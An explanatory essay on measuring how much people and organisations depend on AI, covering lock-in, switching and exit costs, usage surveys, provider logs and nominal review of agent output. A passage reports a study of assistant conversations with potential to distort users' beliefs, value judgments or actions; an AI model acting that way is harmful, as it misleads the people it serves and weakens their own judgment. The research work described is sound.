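# Measuring cumulative reliance on AI systems and thresholds of lock-in

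## What dependence on AI is and what a measurement must decide first

Dependence on AI is the amount by which a person, an organisation or a society would be worse off without the AI systems it now uses. A city depends on its electricity supply in the same way, and a driver who has never learned to read a map depends on satellite navigation. AI systems, especially the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are used for more kinds of work than most earlier tools, so dependence can build up in many places at once and in very small steps. Anyone measuring dependence must first choose what to count, and the things that are easiest to count (users, queries, automated decisions) can be poor indicators of how much would be lost without AI.

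### Use, reliance, dependence and lock-in

A fictional office that settles insurance claims handles 10,000 cases a month, each worth 40 euros, so a month's work is worth 400,000 euros. Staff use AI in 8,000 of the cases, and in 3,000 of those the AI decides the claim and nobody reviews the decision. When the office loses its AI, output drops immediately to 5,000 cases a month. After three months it has recovered to 8,000, where it stays. These figures help to separate several things that people conflate in everyday speech.

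Usage share is the fraction of people who use AI, or of tasks or working hours that involve it, here 80 percent of cases. The delegation rate is the fraction of tasks or decisions that AI completes without substantive human review, here 30 percent. Both measure what happens while the AI is running.

Reliance is also a matter of behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates it from trust, which is a state of mind. A clerk may approve an AI's decision because the queue is long, while privately doubting it. The paper focuses on overreliance, a single failure of judgment in which someone accepts a wrong output or hands over a decision they should have kept. It defines overdependence as a lasting pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgment and learning. Either can arise without the other. The claims office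 could follow its AI into a terrible decision in the first week, with every clerk's skills intact. It could also use AI faultlessly for five years and end up with nobody who can settle a claim alone, a problem that an audit of errors would miss.

Dependence on AI is what would be lost if the AI were withdrawn. The office's immediate withdrawal loss is 5,000 cases, or 200,000 euros, a month. Its lasting withdrawal loss, which remains after people have adapted, is 2,000 cases, or 80,000 euros, a month. Neither loss can be calculated from the 80 percent or the 30 percent.

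This definition of dependence is old. *Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980), a study of how scholars of world politics had used the term, found two meanings going back centuries: being affected by something, and needing something that one would be worse off without. Baldwin argued for the second. A drunk person is affected by alcohol but isn't necessarily dependent on it, as an alcoholic is, and a person with ten drugstores within walking distance would hardly feel dependent on any one of them. The precise version comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1945 that a country's total gain from trade equals the impoverishment it would suffer if trade stopped.

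By Hirschman's equation, every useful thing creates dependence, and more useful things create more, so a high figure does not in itself show harm. To tell whether the claims office has been harmed, we need to know how many cases it handled before it had AI. If it handled 8,000, the lasting loss is equal to the benefit that AI had added. If it handled 9,000, then 1,000 of the 2,000 missing cases are capacity that the office once had and has since lost. Even a lost skill may not matter much. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. It counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

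Lock-in, the last of the four terms, has a wide sense and a narrow one. Kim, Lee and colleagues use the wide sense in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where they argue that "AI lock-in" is already in progress among individuals, societies and nations. By this they mean that excessive reliance erodes human skill and makes people less able to function independently, which leaves them exposed when AI systems fail or are compromised. They expect service disruptions or geopolitical conflict to make the problem far worse. In this wide sense, the claims office might count as locked in on the morning its AI disappeared, although most of its output was back within three months.

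For measurement, it is better to define lock-in more narrowly, as dependence that persists after its original cause has gone because going back has become too costly or too slow. The office's figures do not show whether it is locked in, because they do not show whether it could leave an AI that had stopped being worth its price. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction for civilisation as a whole. It argues that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss of influence, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

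### Why dependence gives the supplier power

The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied the classic account of what dependence does to a relationship. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people or groups "powerful", as if power were a possession. X may dominate Y and give way to Z, so power belongs to a relation between two parties. Emerson located it in the other side's dependence:

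$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}, \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, and the reverse. B's dependence rises with B's stake in the goals that A helps B to reach, and it falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts too. (Emerson wrote "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", but left the exact function to experiment and committed himself only to the directions.)

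Power here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. It shows only when A demands something that B does not want to give, so a supplier that has never made a hard demand may still have a lot of power. In the claims office, this power can be roughly measured by the highest total monthly fee at which the office still does better to keep the supplier. If there is no other provider and staff costs stay the same, that limit is 200,000 euros in the first month after a withdrawal and 80,000 once the office has adapted. If a second provider offers an equally good system for 20,000, the limit falls to about 20,000 plus the cost of switching, though the office uses exactly as much AI as before.

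The supplier also depends on the office for fees, so its advantage is the difference between its power over the office and the office's power over it. Emerson derived four ways to move such a relation back towards balance. The office can care less about what the AI delivers, cultivate alternatives such as a second provider or trained staff, make itself a customer the supplier values more, or join with other offices so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that the demands hurt less, but the imbalance remains. Cost reduction can also mislead surveys, because a manager who has stopped minding the supplier's terms will report less trouble while being just as dependent.

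### Before and after adjustment

Emerson's equations do not include time. Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of a book on international relations first published in 1977, come close to adding it by distinguishing sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the cost that an outside change imposes on a country while its policies stay the same. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after the country has changed its policies in response, including the expense of changing them. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil may look equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Keohane and Nye also warn that an import share alone does not establish vulnerability. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but judging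 its vulnerability to the exporters required knowing how much time and money substitutes would take.

The office's immediate loss corresponds roughly to sensitivity and its lasting loss to vulnerability. The match is imperfect because Keohane and Nye's distinction depends on whether policy has changed, and time is only a proxy for that. In one of their illustrations, a country's costs fall without any new policy as higher prices gradually reduce consumption. If the office got back to 8,000 cases because its clerks remembered the old routines, it lost little besides output. If it hired twenty more clerks, their wages are part of its vulnerability, but a count of settled cases will omit them.

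Baldwin thought that "sensitivity" should not be called dependence. His best evidence was the economist Richard Cooper's observation that trade can be highly sensitive because a country can easily replace foreign goods with its own. By the same reasoning, an office whose AI use rises and falls with the price may need AI less than one whose use stays constant. But Baldwin objected mostly to the label, and the immediate loss is still worth measuring separately, because a firm can go bankrupt during three months at half output even if it would have adapted well by the fourth.

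### Whose dependence, on what, for which function, over what period

Baldwin complained that writers on world politics seldom specified who depends on whom with respect to what. The United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil, but not for arms-control talks. Anyone measuring dependence on AI has to specify the same three things, as well as the time period.

The first decision is whose dependence to measure, because the answer can differ between parties. The office loses a fifth of its output permanently. A veteran clerk may lose nothing, while a recent recruit who has only ever worked with AI may be unable to do the job. Simply adding offices together also doesn't give a figure for the industry. One office that loses its AI can hire experienced people from its neighbours, but this remedy isn't available if every office loses AI in the same week.

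Users can depend on a particular AI provider or on AI in general. Switching cost is the cost of moving from one AI provider to another, and exit cost is the cost of doing the work without AI. Baldwin noted that a country that grows richer through trade comes to depend on trade, though not necessarily on any particular partner. Similarly, an office with five interchangeable providers has a low switching cost, and no single provider has much power over it, but its exit cost may still be ruinous. A study that reports only one of these costs can make the office look either independent or locked in, depending on which one it reports.

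The function matters because an average across tasks can hide a loss of skill in one of them. Reading documents, calculating payments and spotting fraud are separate tasks, and unaided skill, meaning how well a person does a task without AI, may have stayed the same in one and fallen sharply in another. If the 2,000 cases that the office can no longer settle are the hard ones, valuing them at a flat 40 euros each understates the loss.

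The measured loss depends on the period studied. It is 200,000 euros in the first month and 80,000 in the sixth. Keohane and Nye treat total sensitivity as the area under the curve of costs over time, so the total depends on how output recovers. If output climbs in a straight line, the office loses 420,000 euros over the three months. If it stays at 5,000 and then jumps, the loss is 600,000. If the withdrawal came a few years later, the same test could give quite different numbers, because skills fade through disuse at some erosion rate and come back with practice at some relearning rate.

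Emerson held that a theoretical concept has no single proper operational definition, and that different measures of it need not correlate. Two studies of AI dependence can therefore disagree without either being wrong if they use different operational definitions. Both should report how dependent people are, rather than sort everyone into the dependent and the independent, which Baldwin warned against as the "lump-of-dependence fallacy".

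### Thresholds and hysteresis

Dependence might grow smoothly and shrink just as smoothly when conditions change, or it might have thresholds past which going back becomes much harder. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on when the room cools to 18 degrees and off when it warms to 21. At 19.5 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was warming or cooling. Such a system is bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions, and it shows hysteresis, meaning that undoing the cause does not undo the change.

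Suppose a country's claims offices adopt AI once it saves them ten minutes a case, the adoption threshold. Years later, the people who could work without AI have retired, and the offices would stop using it only if the saving fell below two minutes, the return threshold. At a saving of five minutes, offices would use AI only if they had already adopted it. Some mathematical models produce such thresholds, including the one in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), in which a small improvement in AI can cause an abrupt loss of human capability. If such a threshold exists in practice, the useful quantity to track is headroom, which is the estimated distance between present dependence and the threshold, minus a margin for error.

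### Small acts and a total that nobody chose

Each time the AI helps with a claim, the claimant gets an answer sooner and the office saves some work. The office also becomes slightly more dependent on the AI, because a clerk practises a little less and one more procedure relies on the AI being there. These small increases add up until the supplier could extract tens of thousands of euros a month, even though no one at the office ever decided to give it that power. The supplier need not have sought it either. Baldwin observed that the stronger party in a dependent relationship may be rather unhappy with the situation.

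Proportionality requires that a foreseen harm not be too great for the good an act achieves. A doctor applies it when prescribing a drug with a known side effect. The good of one settled claim nearly always outweighs the dependence that claim adds, but almost never outweighs the whole accumulated dependence. The verdict therefore depends on which comparison is the right one, which is a question for the ethics of small contributions.

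This difficulty also affects the evidence. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for any of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers expect repeated instances to compound, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not track how instances added up for each user. Users' ratings cannot fill this gap, because conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This kind of disempowerment differs from dependence, but a study of dependence that examined conversations one at a time would also miss cumulative effects.

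Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. In Emerson's terms, citizens' power over the state equals the state's dependence on them, and AI can shrink that dependence even if the citizens' own need for AI never changes. This can happen as firms, states and individuals each adopt the AI that helps them and those who hold back lose ground, without any person or AI planning it.

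Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence humans have lost. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates, and for politics, the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether humans can still understand it. They would also track how losses in one domain spread to another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. They also leave open where the thresholds lie and how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces them.

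Many of these proposed measures are shares, so the warning about bauxite applies to them. If AI made 40 percent of major corporate decisions, that figure would measure exposure. How hard it would be for people to resume making those decisions would have to be measured separately.

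## Counting how much is used and how much is delegated

When two figures for usage share or delegation rate differ for the same place, the reason is often that they have different denominators. The claims office's 80 percent usage share and 30 percent delegation rate are both fractions of all 10,000 cases. But the company that supplies the AI never sees the 2,000 cases that clerks handle without it, so it would divide the 3,000 cases that AI decides alone by 8,000 and report a delegation rate of 37.5 percent for the same office and month.

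### Choosing the denominator

A few more invented details show how much the answer can vary. Every clerk uses AI at least once a fortnight. Each case involves three decisions: whether the policy covers the claim, whether the claim looks fraudulent, and how much to pay. In the 5,000 cases that clerks handle with AI's help, they check its decisions on coverage and payment but accept its fraud verdict without reading it. Each of those cases takes a clerk 30 minutes, while a case without AI takes 45 minutes and a case that AI decides alone takes none. The office lets AI decide alone only on small claims. These average 200 euros, and all other claims average 3,000 euros.

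| Counted by | Usage share | Delegation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100% | not defined |
| Cases | 80% | 30% |
| Decisions | 80% | 47% |
| Clerks' hours | 63% | 0% |
| Money paid out | 72% | 3% |

The row for hours can mislead because a case that AI takes over completely drops out of the clerks' hours. If the office handed another 2,000 of the assisted cases to AI, its delegation rate by cases would rise from 30 to 50 percent, but its usage share by hours would fall from 63 to 50 percent. A survey of how long clerks spend with AI would therefore show a decline in use.

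Someone worried about unchecked decisions should count decisions, and the finance director will want to count money. To measure dependence, cases are a reasonable place to start, because the clerks would have to take them back if the AI disappeared.

### Surveys of firms and workers

American surveys from the end of 2025 show a similar spread. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets about 20,000 answers, found that about 18 percent of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41 percent of the workforce used generative AI for work. A survey of senior executives, which weights each firm by its number of employees, implied that 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms that used AI of some kind,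 and 54 percent at firms that used large language models.

Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but have only about 27 percent of the jobs, and the largest firms use AI most. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own answers by employment for nearly the same months, the figure rose from 18 to 32 percent, closing 14 points of a 60-point gap. The rest must come from who answered and how they understood the question. For example, Allen mentions that executives may feel pressure to report AI use and that Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use.

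Measured AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. It then began asking about any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). A factory that used AI only to write job adverts could have answered no before the change and yes after it. Allen found that measured use rose by 159 percent in manufacturing when the question changed, compared with 47 percent in professional services.

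Under the new wording, AI use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest rounds by firm size and got 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 23 percent for those with fewer than 20. Willison also noticed that new figures may again not be comparable with earlier ones because, following an executive order, the collection that began on 19 October asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

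AI use looks much smaller when surveys ask how much time people spend using it, rather than whether they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Executives aren't typical workers, and none of these surveys gives AI's share of all working hours.

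Estimates of how often workers use AI also depend on the denominator. In the survey of individuals that Allen used, 12 percent of all workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and 41 percent used it at all. Daily users were therefore about 29 percent of users, close to the 33 percent found in a December 2025 survey that counted only workers who already used generative AI.

Surveys reach people who don't use AI, so they can measure the share of a whole population that does. But they are weak on anything the respondent doesn't know. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. The working paper found employees using AI for work tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that reported using it in a business function. In some of these firms, employees were using AI before any formal adoption.

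### Provider logs

AI companies can observe use directly. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, uses a language model to sort samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude into five types, without showing researchers the text. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task ("translate this document"). In a feedback loop, the user also sends the result back with corrections. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts the other three types (task iteration, validation and learning) as augmentation, where the AI supports work that the user is still doing.

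In the September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on the Claude.ai website. (An API is the channel through which a company's own software calls the model.) *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the next spring's report, used a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 and found slightly more augmentation on the website and a sharp fall in automation through the API. Some of the fall may reflect a change in what was counted, because by then the API sample contained a lot of traffic from the coding tool Claude Code, which splits one job into many small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. The fall therefore does not by itself show that businesses were taking work back.

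A two-way split is also crude. In January, Anthropic (2026) added a measure of the AI's autonomy, and by June Anthropic (2026) was comparing products on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The choice of product can therefore change how much people delegate on the same task.

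A provider can't see what users do after a conversation ends. The person who typed one prompt may have spent an hour rewriting the post, and the one who went 13 rounds may have published the last version without reading it. A provider also can't see work done without AI or with a competitor's AI, and many people use several providers. Its logs can therefore show how much people use its AI, but calculating what share of their work that represents requires data from elsewhere.

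Anthropic's labour-market measure, observed exposure, tracks which of an occupation's tasks people already do with Claude. It gives automated tasks full weight and augmented tasks half, then averages them by the time each task normally takes. A job with 20 percent of its time in automated tasks and 40 percent in augmented ones scores 40 percent. So does a job with 40 percent of its time automated and the rest untouched, although its delegation rate could be twice as high. The half weight is a convention, and reporting the two parts separately would be more useful for studying delegation.

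Other logs count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, covers 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 300 models. Because the data spans many providers, it can show usage shifting from one model to another, which a single company's logs cannot. The researchers never saw the text. An automatic classifier assigned topics to about 0.25 percent of prompts, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. It read prompts only from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

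Token counts measure computing work well, but they are a poor measure of need. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations about building apps used more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Conversations on pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as conversations on statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A hospital could rely on AI to check for dangerous drug combinations while using very few tokens.

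### Traces in finished work

AI's share of a product can be measured directly where tools record who wrote what, and software is the main case. *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 paper by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's production codebase, according to Live in the Future. The figure was in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview in February 2025.

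This AI share is measured against all merged code, so it excludes drafts that people threw away. But a very high share is compatible with people writing about as much code as they used to, because Anthropic's developers also merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2024. If the AI share were exactly 80 percent, the other 20 percent would be 1.6 times the entire earlier output. The actual AI share was higher, so the human part was smaller than that. Code volume may also overstate AI's contribution, since the median employee in an internal poll estimated that output had risen fourfold, compared with the eightfold rise in merged code.

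People also change the denominator when they repeat the figure. The State of AI traced how "80 percent of our code" became "80 percent of our engineers have moved to agents", a claim about people that nobody had measured. A code count doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code before merging it, and it misses help that leaves no record, such as an AI's advice on a design that an engineer then coded by hand. Most office work leaves even less of a record than coding does.

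### Degrees of delegation and nominal review

Using AI a lot is different from delegating a lot to it. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) describes the company's 2025 study of its own engineers and researchers, based on 132 survey responses and 53 interviews. The study found that they used Claude for about 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. But they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their tasks, mostly tedious ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

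Work can be delegated to AI to different degrees. AI can suggest a payment and leave the decision to a clerk. It can also draft the whole decision, which the clerk then checks against the file or approves without reading. An agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, can settle the claim and send the money, and someone may check a sample afterwards or nobody may check at all. The delegation rate includes decisions that clerks approve without reading and those that agents settle. But an unread approval leaves the same record as a careful one, a draft with a clerk's name under it.

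An organisation's own account of its oversight is weak evidence. In the Census working paper, 66 percent of firms using AI said they used it only to augment tasks. A firm whose staff sign AI drafts without reading them could give that answer in good faith.

Review also gets harder as agents produce more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This may well be sensible, but reports of the delegation rate should specify whether people reviewed each decision or only monitored the process.

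Reading time is a simple check on whether staff review the AI's drafts. If reading all the drafts properly would take 20 hours a week and staff spend five, they have properly read at most a quarter, whatever the approval records show. An auditor can also plant errors in the drafts and see how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, a low correction rate is weak evidence of careless review, because the AI may have made few errors.

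### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

Workplace measures don't capture how people delegate decisions about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of delegation in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations' potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make such distortion more likely, including reliance on the AI.

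Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice often don't come back to say so.

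The rate varies widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1 percent in software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of use. If programmers doubled their use, the overall rate would fall even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

The model's rating fell within one level of the human rating over 95 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first filter also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

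The length of a conversation is a poor guide to who is in charge. The study found that some users had the AI write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. Counting turns would misclassify these conversations as close collaboration.

The reliance scale is the closest thing in these logs to a measure of dependence. A moderate rating means the user has difficulty functioning without AI, and a severe rating means they cannot function without it. But the rating depends on what people happen to write. Someone may manage well without the AI even though they say they can't get through the day without it, and the recruit at the claims office who can't settle a claim alone has no reason to mention it.

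### Heavy use and real need

None of these counts measures dependence, because they don't record what people would do without AI. Two groups with the same usage share can depend on AI to very different degrees if only one has kept its skills. In its June report, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their logs and found that the heaviest delegators were as likely as anyone else to say they learned more with AI. But Anthropic cautions that skills can erode while people report learning, so the survey doesn't establish what those users could still do alone.

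A second, hypothetical office uses AI for two things. It summarises 8,000 claims a month, which saves the clerks a minute per claim, and translates 40 claims written in Hungarian, which none of the clerks can read. The summaries account for 99.5 percent of the use. If they stopped, the clerks would spend another 133 hours a month reading the claims themselves. If the translations stopped, the office could not settle any Hungarian claims until it found a translator. How much that matters depends on what a translator charges and how soon one can start.

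## Measuring the cost of changing provider and of giving AI up

If the office that uses AI for its Hungarian claims loses its translation system, it can buy a competing system or hire a translator. Buying another system incurs a switching cost, while hiring the translator incurs an exit cost. These costs can differ greatly. A household can change its electricity supplier in ten minutes, but it would struggle to live without electricity. A low switching cost does not protect a customer if all suppliers raise their prices together, or if the customer wants to stop using AI.

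### An itemised account

The most direct method is to list everything the customer would have to do and put a price on each item. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists several parts of the switching cost for AI. Conversation history, and the personalisation based on it, is hard to move between providers. Firms have integrated coding tools into their software pipelines and set up the credentials that let an AI access other systems. Their staff have tuned prompts and tests to one model's behaviour. A full account would also include the cost of retraining staff, any overlap between the old and new contracts, and the output lost during the move.

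Giving up AI takes less technical work than changing provider but much more labour. The firm has to hire people to do what the AI did or accept lower output. If its staff have lost skills, it also has to wait while they relearn them.

The claims office might estimate its costs like this, in euros:

| Item | Changing provider | Giving AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Moving files and rewriting prompts | 30,000 | – |
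| New connections to payment and policy systems | 70,000 | – |
| Testing and security approval | 40,000 | – |
| Retraining clerks | 35,000 | – |
| Two contracts during the handover | 25,000 | – |
| Lost output | 28,000 | 420,000 in the first three months, then 80,000 a month |
| Total over the first year | 228,000 | 1,140,000 |

When the office changes provider, it loses 10 percent of its usual output for three weeks. For giving up AI, we assume, as before, that output recovers at a constant rate over three months. The exit column omits the cost of new hires and retraining, which would raise the figure, and the savings on AI fees, which would lower it.

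Changing provider is a one-off cost, whereas the cost of giving up AI keeps growing. On these figures, giving up AI becomes more expensive than changing provider after about six weeks. Over five years it costs about 5 million euros, more than twenty times as much. The ratio between the two costs therefore depends on the period chosen, so it is clearer to report an exit cost as a transition cost plus a monthly cost.

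If a competitor offers an equally good system for 20,000 euros a month and the office plans two years ahead, the switching cost adds 9,500 euros a month to the competitor's price. The current provider can therefore charge up to about 29,500 a month before the office gains by leaving. If every provider raised its price together, that limit would rise to about 80,000. An estimate of the switching cost alone would miss most of the office's exposure to price increases.

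People drawing up an itemised account forget items that nobody invoices, such as a clerk's knowledge of where one model tends to go wrong.

### Inferring the cost from prices

Economists have also tried to infer switching costs from how firms and customers behave. Much of the theory comes from Paul Klemperer, whose *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) analysed two firms selling over two periods. In the first period, no customer is attached to either firm. In the second, anyone who moves has to pay a switching cost $s$, so a customer of firm A who sees no other difference between the products stays as long as

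$$p_A \le p_B + s.$$

Each firm can therefore charge its existing customers more than it could if they were free to move. If $s$ is high enough, prices can be as high as if the firms had colluded. But both firms foresee this, so they compete hard for customers in the first period and may even sell at a loss. This means a low price or a generous free version doesn't show that switching costs are low, because the provider may be paying to acquire customers who will find it hard to leave later.

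A firm that charges everyone the same price will lose new customers if it raises that price to exploit existing ones. The AI market has many new customers. By Taboga's estimates, weekly use on the model marketplace OpenRouter rose almost eightfold between January and July 2026. If growth slows, providers will have less reason to hold prices down, and switching costs that mattered little before may begin to raise customers' bills.

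Oz Shy's *A Quick-and-Easy Method for Estimating Switching Costs* (2002) offers a formula that needs only prices and market shares. Suppose that two firms sell the same product and that serving a customer costs them nothing. Firm A has $N_A$ customers who pay $p_A$, and firm B has $N_B$ customers who pay $p_B$. To win A's customers, B would have to undercut A's price by slightly more than their switching cost, $S_A$. B would then serve the whole market, but at a price of only about $p_A - S_A$. Shy assumes that A charges the highest price at which this would not be worth B's while:

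$$p_B N_B = (p_A - S_A)(N_A + N_B)$$

Rearranging gives the switching cost of A's customers:

$$S_A = p_A - \frac{N_B}{N_A + N_B}\,p_B$$

If A has 600 client offices paying 10,000 euros a month and B has 400 paying 9,000, the switching cost for A's clients is 10,000 minus 40 percent of 9,000, or 6,400 euros. With yearly prices, the same formula gives 76,800 euros. Anyone using the formula therefore has to decide what period one purchase covers, which is not obvious for a subscription.

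The method does not work for free products. If both firms charge nothing, the formula gives a switching cost of zero, even if moving would take every customer a week of work. If A is free and B charges 20 euros, the estimate for A's users is negative.

The method can fail for paid AI too. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, processed about 80 percent of tokens at an average price of 1.86 dollars per million. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 0.23 dollars. If the two groups are treated as two firms, Shy's formula gives users of open models a switching cost of minus 1.26 dollars per million tokens, which makes no sense. The formula assumes identical products and no cost per unit, and neither assumption holds for AI. Some customers pay more for closed models because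 they find them more reliable, and a formula based on prices can't separate that preference from the difficulty of switching.

### People who use several models

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) conclude that the costs of switching between AI models are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab. They drew on a late-2025 survey of 237 AI users, recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks. Among the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4 percent had used at least two models in the previous six months and 52.9 percent at least three.

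Using several AI models doesn't necessarily make it easy to leave one of them. Someone may use two because each is better at something, but keep most of their work and history with one. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed ten people for four days and then interviewed them. All ten regularly used at least two models, which was a condition of taking part. Yet four of them sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to another seemed like more effort than it was likely to be worth. One, a wildlife photographer, thought it could take a whole day to give Claude the background Gemini already had about their passion for birds. Ten people are too few to show how common this reluctance is among people who use several models.

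Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. They found that 43.5 percent would keep their plan, 21.7 percent would downgrade, 20.3 percent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 percent would stop using AI tools altogether. If the ten people in the last group meant this literally, they would lose very little by giving AI up. But they could have moved to a free version instead, so their answer may reflect annoyance more than calculation.

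Records of what customers did avoid that problem, though they are hard to interpret. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Customers adopted new models within weeks, and popular apps used a mix of models. But demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per million input tokens and scored 72.9 percent on a coding benchmark, against Claude's 60.4. When Claude 3.7 came out, it visibly drew use away from the older Claude 3.5 but not from competitors' models.

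Fradkin leaves open whether customers stayed because Claude was better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or because of its brand or its integration with coding tools. Only some of these reasons would count as switching costs. OpenRouter gives customers one standard interface to every model, which removes much of the technical work of switching, so its data probably understate switching costs for a firm that has built its systems around one provider. An app that uses five models may still have many users who each use only one.

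Market shares can also mislead. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Weekly use of those models nearly tripled over the same period, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, so their share could have fallen without any customer leaving, because use of other models grew faster. Taboga also mentions that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese provider DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If so, Lindy presumably expected the move to cost less than that, which gives a rough upper limit on its switching cost.

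### Moving a long conversation

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured one small part of the financial cost of switching providers in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*. Each time a user adds to a conversation, the model needs the earlier text as well. Providers store their processing of that text in a cache and charge much less when they can reuse it. A new provider has no cache of the conversation, so it charges the full rate. Lu and colleagues sent identical histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and to a Qwen model that had not.

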